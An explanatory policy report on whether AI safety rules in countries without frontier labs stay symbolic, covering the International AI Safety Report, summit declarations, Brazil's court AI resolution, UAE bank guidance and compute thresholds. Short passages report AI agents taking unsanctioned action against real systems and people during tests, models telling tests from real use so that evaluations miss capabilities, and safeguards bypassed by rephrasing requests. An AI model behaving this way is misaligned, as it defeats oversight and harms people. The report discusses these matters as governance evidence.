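# AI safety rules in countries without frontier labs, and the risk that they stay symbolic

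## Countries without frontier labs and the safety findings they receive

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and nearly all of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. Their models are general-purpose, which means they can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions, and other firms build products on them. People use these models almost everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated in 2023, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10 per cent. Developing a leading system from scratch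 costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which partly explains why so few countries host a frontier developer.

### Governing from outside

A country without frontier labs is one where no frontier developer has its headquarters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, says each such country has to govern models built elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax". This is slightly overstated, because a government can tax sales on its own territory and license the use of an AI product in a hospital or a bank. But it cannot easily set conditions on training, which determines much of what a model can do. To take an example from the paper, whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on the data and safety tuning the developer chose. Every product built on the model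 inherits the result, and if the model can produce such images, they can appear wherever it is available.

Which countries count as having no frontier lab is partly a matter of convention. Schwab and colleagues use a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and take their figure of 10^26 from a 2025 Californian statute. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of 30 July 2026. The UK is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but its parent company, Alphabet, is based in California. The UK belongs to the group only if labs are classified by their parent company's location. Schwab and colleagues include all three countries in their sample.

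That seems the right call for now, though the threshold rests on estimates and stays fixed while the frontier moves. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report* on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. A French company could cross the threshold and still be far behind the leaders. Having a company below the frontier also doesn't solve a government's problem. The French government can summon Mistral, but that gives it no power over the more capable models that French people and firms also use.

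The group is very mixed, ranging from Japan, whose nominee to the Report's advisory panel was the chief technology officer of Sony, to Rwanda, whose nominee runs a technology policy centre. "Middle power" fits Japan better than Rwanda. Schwab and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for countries that host no frontier developer but have a market, regional influence or a record of regulating that gives them some leverage over how companies deploy models. Their sample of twenty includes Kenya and Nigeria but not Rwanda. Because the sample leaves out the states with the least leverage, its findings probably make the wider group look better than it is.

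### The International AI Safety Report

These countries get much of their knowledge about the risks of frontier models from abroad, and the most substantial document is the *International AI Safety Report*. The report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it, according to the British government's page on the report's principles and procedures (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

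Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the second edition, with a team of more than 30 and a wider group of over 100 experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat. Reviewers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from organisations such as the African Centre for Technology Studies. The writers had full discretion over the text. Under the procedures, they should explain where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views when there is no consensus.

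Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, non-consensual intimate imagery, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The evidence for these uses is uneven. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The strongest evidence on weapons is indirect. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated answers to loss of control, a scenario in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks include the weakening of people's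 own judgement as they rely on AI tools, and effects on employment. Bengio and colleagues found no overall loss of jobs but some falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations.

According to the findings, safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the model after its release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had started to make them legal requirements.

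The February edition draws on evidence from before December 2025, and its assessment that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control is now dated. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts in July 2026 of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These events still fall some way short of a system that nobody can control, but a ministry that drafts rules from the February edition alone is relying on evidence that predates them.

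Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence leaves its people exposed in the meantime. They do not say which side to err on. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

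A country without frontier labs still has to work out which of the findings matter there, and for whom. The second edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability, and warns that risks may take different forms in different countries, depending on adoption, infrastructure and institutions. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

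### What governments committed to by backing it

The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, described the Report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel". A little over 30 states and international bodies nominated the panel's members, who advised on the Report. The primary documents therefore support a narrower claim than the common one that about thirty countries back the Report.

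Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), on the chair's website, count those that nominated experts to the *International AI Safety Report* panel: 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies. The nations include Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Singapore, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. China is among them, but the United States is not. The British government's July 2025 list of panel members included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the country was no longer listed by the time of publication. If the UK, France and Canada are counted as having no frontier developers, as Schwab and colleagues count them, China is the only one of the 29 that has its own. Almost all the governments that nominated experts therefore receive safety findings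 about systems developed in other countries.

A nomination obliged them to do very little. According to the same British list, members advise the chair on the content and "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. Bengio and colleagues add in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development. Only two ministers, from the UK and India, signed forewords.

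Under the panel's terms, the closest thing a government has to a duty is promoting the findings at home, which it can do with little effort. Australia has done about as much as those terms required. It was still looking for a nominee in July 2025 and later sent Liming Zhu of the national science agency. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources now has a web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, that names him, describes the findings and repeats that they come without specific policy recommendations.

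Whom a country sends may matter more. In the July 2025 list, Kenya and Nigeria had nominated people from the ministries responsible for the digital economy, Singapore a senior official of its media and data regulator, Brazil and Chile university academics, and Mexico the managing director of a company. Findings presumably get into draft laws faster when the person who brings them back works near the drafters, though nobody appears to have tested this.

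### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits that gave rise to the Report have since moved away from its subject. At Bletchley, governments declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". There, and in Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies agreed in broad terms to address the risks but avoided binding rules, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the name had changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty* summarized the Paris declaration as a call for AI that is inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. The United States and the UK both declined to sign it.

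India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and nearly everyone returned. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the closing declaration. More joined later, and the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The countries listed include the United States, China, Japan and Rwanda.

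The declaration's wording helps to explain the turnout. Signatories "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for reskilling workers. They "recognize" a Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, which is the item closest to the concerns of the *International AI Safety Report*. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk"; the relevant passage refers to security, trust and "industry-led voluntary measures". Its strongest promises are to "work to foster shared understanding" and to remain "committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It sets no deadline or reporting duty and creates no body to check compliance. Companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration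 on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one of them, a plan to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

In *India AI Impact Summit*, The Indian Express called the declaration a diplomatic victory for India and said the real challenge was getting signatories to carry out what they had endorsed. That is fair but understates the difficulty, because a government that has only taken note of something has hardly anything to carry out.

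The list of 90 countries that endorsed the declaration is also a poor guide to who is regulating. It includes Myanmar but not Nigeria, which Schwab and colleagues single out, along with Kenya, for drafting some of the most demanding duties on model suppliers in their sample.

The UN has since added a second source of findings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose remit covers wider concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. According to Brookings' briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel's first report informed a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, for which the UN convened all 193 member states.

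### Binding law, soft law, and the parties they address

None of these documents is law in any country. To turn a finding into an obligation, a government has to write its own rule.

Binding law is a rule in force that creates enforceable duties for those it names. One example is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which places obligations on companies that supply general-purpose models. Soft law is guidance, codes and principles that create no legally enforceable duty in themselves. The G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 produced soft law for "the most advanced AI systems", and sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied belong to its group of supporting countries. Soft law can still change behaviour, for instance when a buyer writes a code into a contract.

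The other distinction is whether a rule addresses providers or deployers. A provider builds or supplies an AI model or system, as OpenAI does with its GPT models. A deployer uses one. For example, a Brazilian court that works with an AI tool is a deployer, and a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice governs such use within the judiciary. For countries without frontier labs, the main difference is location. Deployers are in the country and have a local address and regulator, while the providers of the most capable models, who decide what those models can do, are abroad.

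Governments in this position have still written many rules. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined, which were risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of those provisions are in binding law. That figure covers only civilian rules and comes from a draft whose dataset is still under revision, but it would take a very large correction to make most of the provisions binding. The figure also doesn't measure how much the binding provisions achieve, and a statute without a budget or an inspector may do less than a widely used voluntary code. The open questions are whether countries without frontier labs can make rules that fit their own conditions and bind the companies that matter, and how anyone would know if one of them had done so.

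## How to tell a working rule from a symbolic one

A symbolic framework signals commitment but does not change what companies or authorities do. Scholars described such frameworks long before AI regulation, in fields including American utility regulation, schooling, foreign aid and human rights. These scholars disagree about why governments produce symbolic frameworks and whether they do any good. Each explanation suggests a different place to look for the gap between a rule and what people do.

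### Why governments adopt rules they do not carry out

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a law can have most of its political effect on the day it passes. A large, unorganised public worried about a threat takes the statute as reassurance and stops paying attention. Small organised groups, often the regulated firms, keep watching how officials apply the law, and they get the tangible benefits. His examples included American regulation of monopolies and utilities. Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants from Bangladesh, argue similarly in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026) that an unenforceable framework leads citizens to believe they are protected and lets a government look ready for AI when it isn't.

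Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt formal offices, programmes and written procedures because the people around them consider these proper. They argued that this structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps control the daily work, which most theorists had assumed was its purpose. General rules often fit the work badly, however, and an organisation that enforced them strictly would expose its own failures. So it lets the daily work differ from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers set vague goals, leave staff to sort out problems informally and keep inspection to a minimum. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore the cure rate.

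The paper is theoretical, with illustrations but no data set of its own. It suggests that we should expect decoupling wherever outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't check a school leaver in the same way. AI safety seems closer to the school than to the car factory, because when no disaster happens it is hard to know whether a rule prevented one.

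Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study economic development, applied the idea to whole states in *Looking Like a State* (2013). They call it isomorphic mimicry when a government copies the appearance of institutions that work elsewhere without becoming able to do what those institutions do. They also warn of premature load-bearing, in which a government weakens an already weak agency by giving it more work than it can handle.

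Bangladesh's AI policy, released in early 2026, looks at risk of staying symbolic. It proposes seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, but the country's major government databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect the proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials from an existing ministry division, most of whom know little about machine learning. This is a forecast about a policy only months old, but they spent a decade inside that bureaucracy.

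Copied law can work when a country adapts it to local conditions or its people already know the law's basic principles. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard, 2003) compared the effectiveness of legal institutions in 49 countries, some of which had developed their own legal order and others of which had imported one. Countries that imported law without either advantage had less effective institutions. How a country received its law mattered more than the legal family it came from, such as English common law or French civil law.

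The study compared whole legal systems, many of them received under colonial rule, so it cannot predict what will happen to a single AI statute. But it is evidence against the idea that a country can solve the problem by choosing a better foreign model.

### Whether an empty promise can gain force later

Defenders of weak commitments often say that they are a start, because citizens later hold their government to even the vague promises it signed. The long record of human rights treaties can be used to test this claim.

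In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared each state's record of political killing, torture and imprisonment from 1976 to 1999 with its ratification of the main UN human rights treaties and its ties to international non-governmental organisations. Ratification did not improve a government's practice, and in some analyses it was associated with worse repression. Countries with more ties to international civil society had better records. They called this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify for show, but the growing legitimacy of human rights gives activists something to use against them.

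Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that a treaty's effect depends on domestic politics, so an average over all countries can hide it. She found the clearest improvements in countries between stable democracy, where people have little need of a treaty, and stable autocracy, where they have little chance of using one successfully in court or in politics.

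These results are more alike than they seem, because in both the pressure comes from people outside the government and signing achieves little by itself. An empty commitment on AI could therefore gain force if it gave somebody grounds for a complaint and somewhere to take it. Human rights treaties are binding and name specific rights, whereas signatories of the New Delhi declaration are mainly asked to take note of voluntary initiatives. A campaigner could cite the declaration in a speech but would struggle to base a complaint on it.

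It also matters who would complain. Chowdhury and Das think the people most exposed to unregulated AI, among them rural women and informal workers, are the least likely to invoke the protections that AI policies promise. If they are right, the power to complain does more good when an organised body holds it, such as a consumer agency or a bar association. This fits Edelman's account, in which organised groups are the ones still paying attention after a law has passed.

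Morin and Gold (2014) offer some further support for the defence. In *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, they studied why developing countries adopt intellectual property rules that go against their own interests. Coercion tended to start the process but faded over time, and other mechanisms, including socialisation, largely took its place. So a rule that a government first accepted under pressure can come to seem normal. But they explain how foreign rules enter domestic law, and a government can get used to having a law it does not apply. Meyer and Rowan are less cynical about ceremony than their terms suggest. They thought that people who publicly commit to a structure often work informally to keep things running, which may be the best anyone can do with a rule that fits badly.

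### Seven questions to ask of a framework

The theories suggest some questions that a government cannot easily satisfy with appearances:

1. Does the text name who must act, and what they must do? A statement that AI should be safe names nobody who could fail to comply.
2. Is the rule in force? A bill or a strategy may become a duty later, but nobody can breach it yet.
3. Can someone decide whether the duty has arisen? "Report serious incidents" is hard to apply until a company knows which incidents count and how long it has.
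4. Does the result reach an authority with powers over the party that produced it?
5. Does that authority have money and staff for the task?
6. Does a breach have a consequence? It may be a fine, but an order to withdraw a product or the loss of a licence or a contract can work as well.
7. Is there evidence of use, such as a filed report, an inspection, an order or a changed product?

The questions about triggers, recipients and consequences are adapted from a scheme that Schwab and colleagues apply to incident reporting. Under that scheme, a duty needs an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and is unenforceable in practice if any is missing. They add that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period. That seems too strict, since judges regularly decide whether someone acted "without undue delay", but a fixed deadline does mean the authority doesn't have to argue about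 whether someone acted in time.

The mapping covers what rules require but not what happens in practice. It records an authority's powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability. Decoupling would occur in the areas it omits, so the questions about funding and use are also needed.

Some answers matter more than others, so they can't be added into a score. A rule that names nobody fails, however good the rest of its text is. Good evidence that companies have changed their behavior outweighs most defects in the text, and a rule with a perfect text but no sign of use after several years is suspect.

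### A declaration, a court rule and a central bank's guidance

The questions distinguish the New Delhi declaration from two other AI governance documents. Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) governs AI in the country's courts. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its Guidance Note in 2026 for the financial institutions it licenses.

| Question | New Delhi declaration | CNJ Resolution 615 | UAE Central Bank guidance |
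|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer and act | None; signatories take note of voluntary initiatives | Courts must classify, monitor and, if necessary, withdraw AI tools, and report adverse events | Licensed institutions need a yearly outside review of AI suppliers' cybersecurity |
| In force | Endorsed, but creates no duty | Yes, as binding law | Issued, but as guidance |
| Decidable trigger | None | Fairly clear for banned uses, less so for "adverse events" | Clear, because the review is annual |
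| Authority receives the result | No such body | The CNJ and its AI committee | The Central Bank has powers; whether it routinely sees the reviews is uncertain |
| Funded and staffed | No such body | A working committee with a small secretariat; budget uncertain | An established supervisor; AI expertise uncertain |
| Consequence | None | Corrective orders, suspension or withdrawal of a tool | Risk to the licence |
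| Evidence of use | Nothing to enforce | A survey of courts, and low use of the official register | An expert's account |

The declaration fails on the first line and has no way to recover further down. The other two need more explanation.

The CNJ has unusual authority over the parties it regulates. Under the Brazilian constitution, it oversees the courts' administration and finances and judges' official duties, and it can issue regulations, as the article *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) explains. So it did not have to wait for Brazil's general AI bill, which has been in the legislature for more than three years.

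CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires a court that develops or buys an AI tool to classify its risk, preferably during testing. High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring. Courts may not use AI to rank people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their testimony is. They also may not base a decision on a tool that predicts reoffending from someone's personality traits, or use biometric data to recognise emotions. A court that finds that a tool is banned, or has a discriminatory bias that the court cannot remove, must stop using it and record the reasons on Sinapses, the judiciary's platform for storing and auditing AI models.

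A National Committee on AI in the Judiciary helps the CNJ supervise all this. It can order a court to reclassify a tool or carry out an impact assessment, either on its own initiative or after a reasoned request. It must respect the courts' autonomy as far as possible.

The resolution also requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the CNJ can respond with corrective orders. Schwab and colleagues found a complete reporting chain in only one other of their twenty jurisdictions, the EU. The duty is weakened by the lack of a clear trigger, because the resolution's article on definitions covers nineteen terms, including "prompt" and "explainability", but not "adverse event". A judge who finds an invented precedent in a draft ruling and deletes it may reasonably wonder whether to report it.

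Schwab and colleagues object more broadly that one state body here reports to another and nobody outside hears of it. That is fair for incident reports, but when there are signs that a tool has violated fundamental rights, the CNJ lets the Brazilian bar association, public prosecutors and other entitled bodies see the impact assessments and petition the committee to consider an audit. These are organised groups with lawyers and a reason to complain, so the resolution provides the kind of access that, on Simmons's account, helps a weak commitment gain force.

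There is less evidence of use. CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025) records the AI committee's meeting on 7 November 2025, eight months after the resolution. Two days earlier, the committee had written to state, federal and labour courts, giving them ten days to list their AI projects. Members noted that few courts were using Sinapses and that somebody needed to find out why. The plan for continuous monitoring and the committee's own rules of procedure were still proposals. When lawyers asked for access to the courts' AI tools, the committee decided to reply that it was still working out which systems existed.

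The minutes record no incident reports or corrective orders, though one meeting is weak evidence that there were none. But the committee is asking courts what AI they have, which suggests it is at an early stage of supervising that AI, and low use of the register will make supervision harder.

The Emirati guidance, by contrast, is not formally law, but it comes from a body that can put a bank out of business. As Schwab and colleagues describe it, the guidance requires a suitably qualified outside party to review the cybersecurity of third-party AI providers every year. It also defines the class of systems it covers, unlike the four other financial-sector documents in their sample. An expert who reviewed their findings on the UAE said the guidance works as hard law in practice, because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

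The mapping found no duty to report serious AI incidents anywhere in the UAE, and the country's risk-assessment provisions do not require anyone to share the results with a named authority. The Central Bank may therefore have to request the information it needs. The evidence that institutions obey is an expert's judgement about incentives, which is plausible but weaker than a record of banks that changed their suppliers or lost a licence. Like Resolution 615, the guidance does not cover the developers of the underlying models.

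### Guidance that compels

The Emirati case is one of three in which Schwab and colleagues found that a document's legal form was misleading about its effect. Japan, the second, has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and go through verification before release and after any major model update. Companies have to comply if they want a government contract, but not if they sell only to private customers.

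A Japanese expert said in an interview that the habit extends beyond purchasing, and that those who receive guidance from a ministry take it to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The ministry's guidance named no supplier, but everyone understood which one it meant.

Chile's national consumer agency issued a recommendation on transparency about AI, which industry resisted at first. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites have since begun to identify themselves as AI. This is the only one of the three cases with evidence that a product changed, although other causes, such as foreign companies using one design everywhere, could explain part of the change. The expert also thought that authorities that know their sector can keep up with the technology better than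 a legislature can, but accepted that rules made this way have a democratic deficit.

Canada's voluntary AI code shows that companies do not automatically follow guidance. A Canadian expert told the same researchers that the code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The force of guidance seems to depend on what its issuer can do to a recipient who ignores it. A Japanese ministry can withhold a contract and the UAE's Central Bank can withhold a licence, whereas a developer abroad loses little by not signing the Canadian code. Chile fits this explanation less well, unless companies took the agency's recommendation as a sign of how it would treat complaints.

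This evidence comes from a small number of people. Schwab and colleagues held interviews for only three of their twenty jurisdictions, Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied on experts to check written reports for the rest. They acknowledge that reading legal texts alone could not have uncovered the three cases. There may be many more such cases, and there may also be guidance that companies quietly ignore even though an expert believes they follow it.

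In the seven questions, "in force" should therefore test more than legal form. If a text is only guidance, it is useful to find out whether its issuer already has some power over the people it addresses and whether they expect the issuer to use it. Guidance works best for a government's own suppliers and for licensed firms such as banks, but it is easier than a statute to withdraw or reinterpret when a new minister or governor arrives.

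### Symbolic or merely young

Most AI frameworks are recent, and almost any new framework will fail the questions about staff, money and use. Even the EU, which had the most resources, was late, though that alone doesn't make its AI Act symbolic. Member states had until August 2025 to meet a series of governance milestones under the Act, and by Chowdhury and Das's count only eight of the 27 had formally designated their enforcement bodies.

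Age is still a useful first check if one compares it with what the government promised. Indonesia launched an AI strategy in 2020 that called for an ethics council, and in April 2026 Chowdhury and Das reported that the council did not exist. Ghana launched its strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the Responsible AI Office it promised did not exist either. Indonesia's delay is harder to excuse because Ghana's office could hardly open before the cabinet approved the strategy, although the wait for approval is itself a sign of low priority.

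Rwanda's AI policy shows how easily a single figure can mislead. The government approved the policy in April 2023 at an estimated cost of US$76.5 million over five years, of which it had raised US$1.2 million, less than 2 per cent. The figure for money raised also dates from 2023, so it can't show what the government did afterwards. Better evidence is that the Responsible AI Office had still not opened three years later. However, the policy concentrates on particular problems such as access to healthcare and farm productivity, and the share of Rwandans online rose from 26 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2024. Rwanda seems to be building some of what a working policy would need, but its regulator is still only planned.

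Promises of reform deserve less credit. Meyer and Rowan describe them as one way an organisation copes with a gap between its structure and its work, by conceding that the present is unsatisfactory and pointing to a better future. A promise counts as evidence only if it comes with a date and a responsible person, and someone later checks whether it was kept. Meyer and Rowan also predict that an organisation with a ceremonial structure will avoid inspecting itself, so it is a sign of a working rule when an authority looks for problems with its own rule and records them.

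Resolution 615 does fairly well by this standard. The committee itself identified the low use of Sinapses, published the fact, and assigned two named members to diagnose the problem and propose a new role for the platform. It also scheduled its next meeting for 28 November 2025, when it expected to see the results of its survey of the courts. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) later changed the article on the committee's membership. This shows that someone is maintaining the rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule works, because a purely ceremonial committee would also update its membership. Better evidence would be a rise in the number of tools that courts register, or a first order to withdraw one.

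## Turning a scientific finding into a legal duty

The *International AI Safety Report* found that developers' tests could not rule out that their models could help a novice develop biological weapons. This finding is hard to turn into law. A scientific review can report the uncertainty without resolving it, but someone drafting a rule has to decide which models it covers, how to determine whether a particular model is covered, who assesses the risk, what test they run, which result counts as failing, and what happens to a company whose model fails.

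A government could avoid most of these decisions by punishing anyone who uses AI to build a biological weapon, but that law would apply only after somebody had tried. A model acquires its knowledge of pathogens during training. As Schwab and colleagues point out, nobody can detect such a capability by examining a single application, because one model serves many purposes. A rule meant to prevent the harm therefore has to apply to the developer, preferably before the model is released.

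### Which models the rule covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) introduced general-purpose AI as a legal category. It defines such a model as one that can do many distinct tasks, can form part of other firms' products, and learns from a large amount of data by self-supervision, predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels. This definition describes how versatile a model is but gives little indication of how dangerous it is, so the EU uses a separate trigger to identify the riskiest models.

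Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or something close to it, in 17 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Most would be of little use in a rule on biological weapons. Just over two thirds leave out the ability to do many kinds of task, and 18 define generative AI only by what it produces, such as text or images. A rule with that scope applies equally to a small image generator and a frontier model. That is fine for a duty to label AI-generated pictures, but a rule on pathogens would burden many harmless products to reach a few dangerous ones.

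Half of the definitions describe a model. Only four clearly describe a system, meaning a model together with the components needed to run it, and many of the rest mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology". The choice affects who has to comply, because a duty attached to the model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to the system can fall on a pharmacy chain that put a chatbot on its website and cannot remove information from the underlying model.

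Binding instruments are the least likely to define the class of models they govern. Schwab and colleagues found twenty, and only five include a definition: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it, an Australian online safety standard, and Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice. The Australian standard applies to suppliers of internet services and the Brazilian resolution applies to courts, so a country drafting a duty for developers can copy binding definitions only from the EU and South Korea.

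The other fifteen may still be well drafted. A law against sexual images of children doesn't need to define general-purpose AI, because the image is illegal whatever tool produced it. The missing definitions matter mainly when a government wants to act on a model's capabilities before anyone misuses them.

### Training compute as a trigger

Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition use a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both to determine whether the model is in scope. A company then has to judge whether the description fits its model. Only the EU and South Korea add a measurable trigger, and both use training compute in FLOP.

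In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that count as "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but then it has to make the case itself. It can change the threshold as technology develops.

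A common rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of training compute from two figures. One is the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so the total is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

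6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is well above the European line but has only about a third of the compute needed to reach South Korea's, which is 10^26. Small changes in what one assumes can change the legal result:

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25 | Reaches South Korea's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
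| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 billion, out of 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The last row describes a common design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. An outsider who knew the model's full size but not this detail would overestimate its compute tenfold.

A regulator abroad has trouble getting these inputs, because developers of closed models often keep the parameter and token counts secret and the records are kept on computers in another country. Outside estimates help when a model is far above the threshold. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He calls such forecasts speculative, but even if the GPT-4.5 estimate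 were three times too high, the model would still be above 10^26. For a model estimated at 1.2 × 10^26, an error of a quarter could put it below the threshold, and the regulator would have to ask the company. The EU's duty to notify helps because the company has to come forward first, though the regulator still relies on the company's calculations.

The unit causes confusion. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the Korean threshold as a number of operations per second, which would measure how fast a computer runs, but the Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for learning. A drafter who made the same mistake in a statute would be regulating the speed of hardware instead of the amount of computation used to train a model.

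Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. Developers know the figure before testing begins, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But a small model specialised in biology could fall below both thresholds and still contain more knowledge about pathogens than a large chatbot. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, notes that further training after the main run and extra computation at the time of use have greatly improved how models handle complex problems. A threshold on training compute misses the gains from computation at the time of use. The report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no numerical threshold. That follows the science better, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it.

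For a country without frontier labs, a compute threshold still seems the better starting point, provided that an authority can also apply the rules to a model that falls below it. A ministry with few specialists can check a compute figure, even an estimated one, against a threshold more easily than it can judge a model's capabilities from scratch.

### The European duties and the code behind them

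Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places four main duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article doesn't mention biological weapons.

The safety and security chapter of the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing detail. It lists systemic risks that companies should consider, including major accidents, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the Code therefore has a specific reason to ask what its model could teach a novice about pathogens.

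The Code's legal effect is limited, however. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't follow it must show compliance another way. But it does not confer a presumption of conformity, under which an authority assumes that a company meeting a standard also meets the law. Schwab and colleagues explain that only a harmonised European standard published in the EU's Official Journal can do that, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. They also report that the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, on the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect". The Code therefore binds only the companies that sign it.

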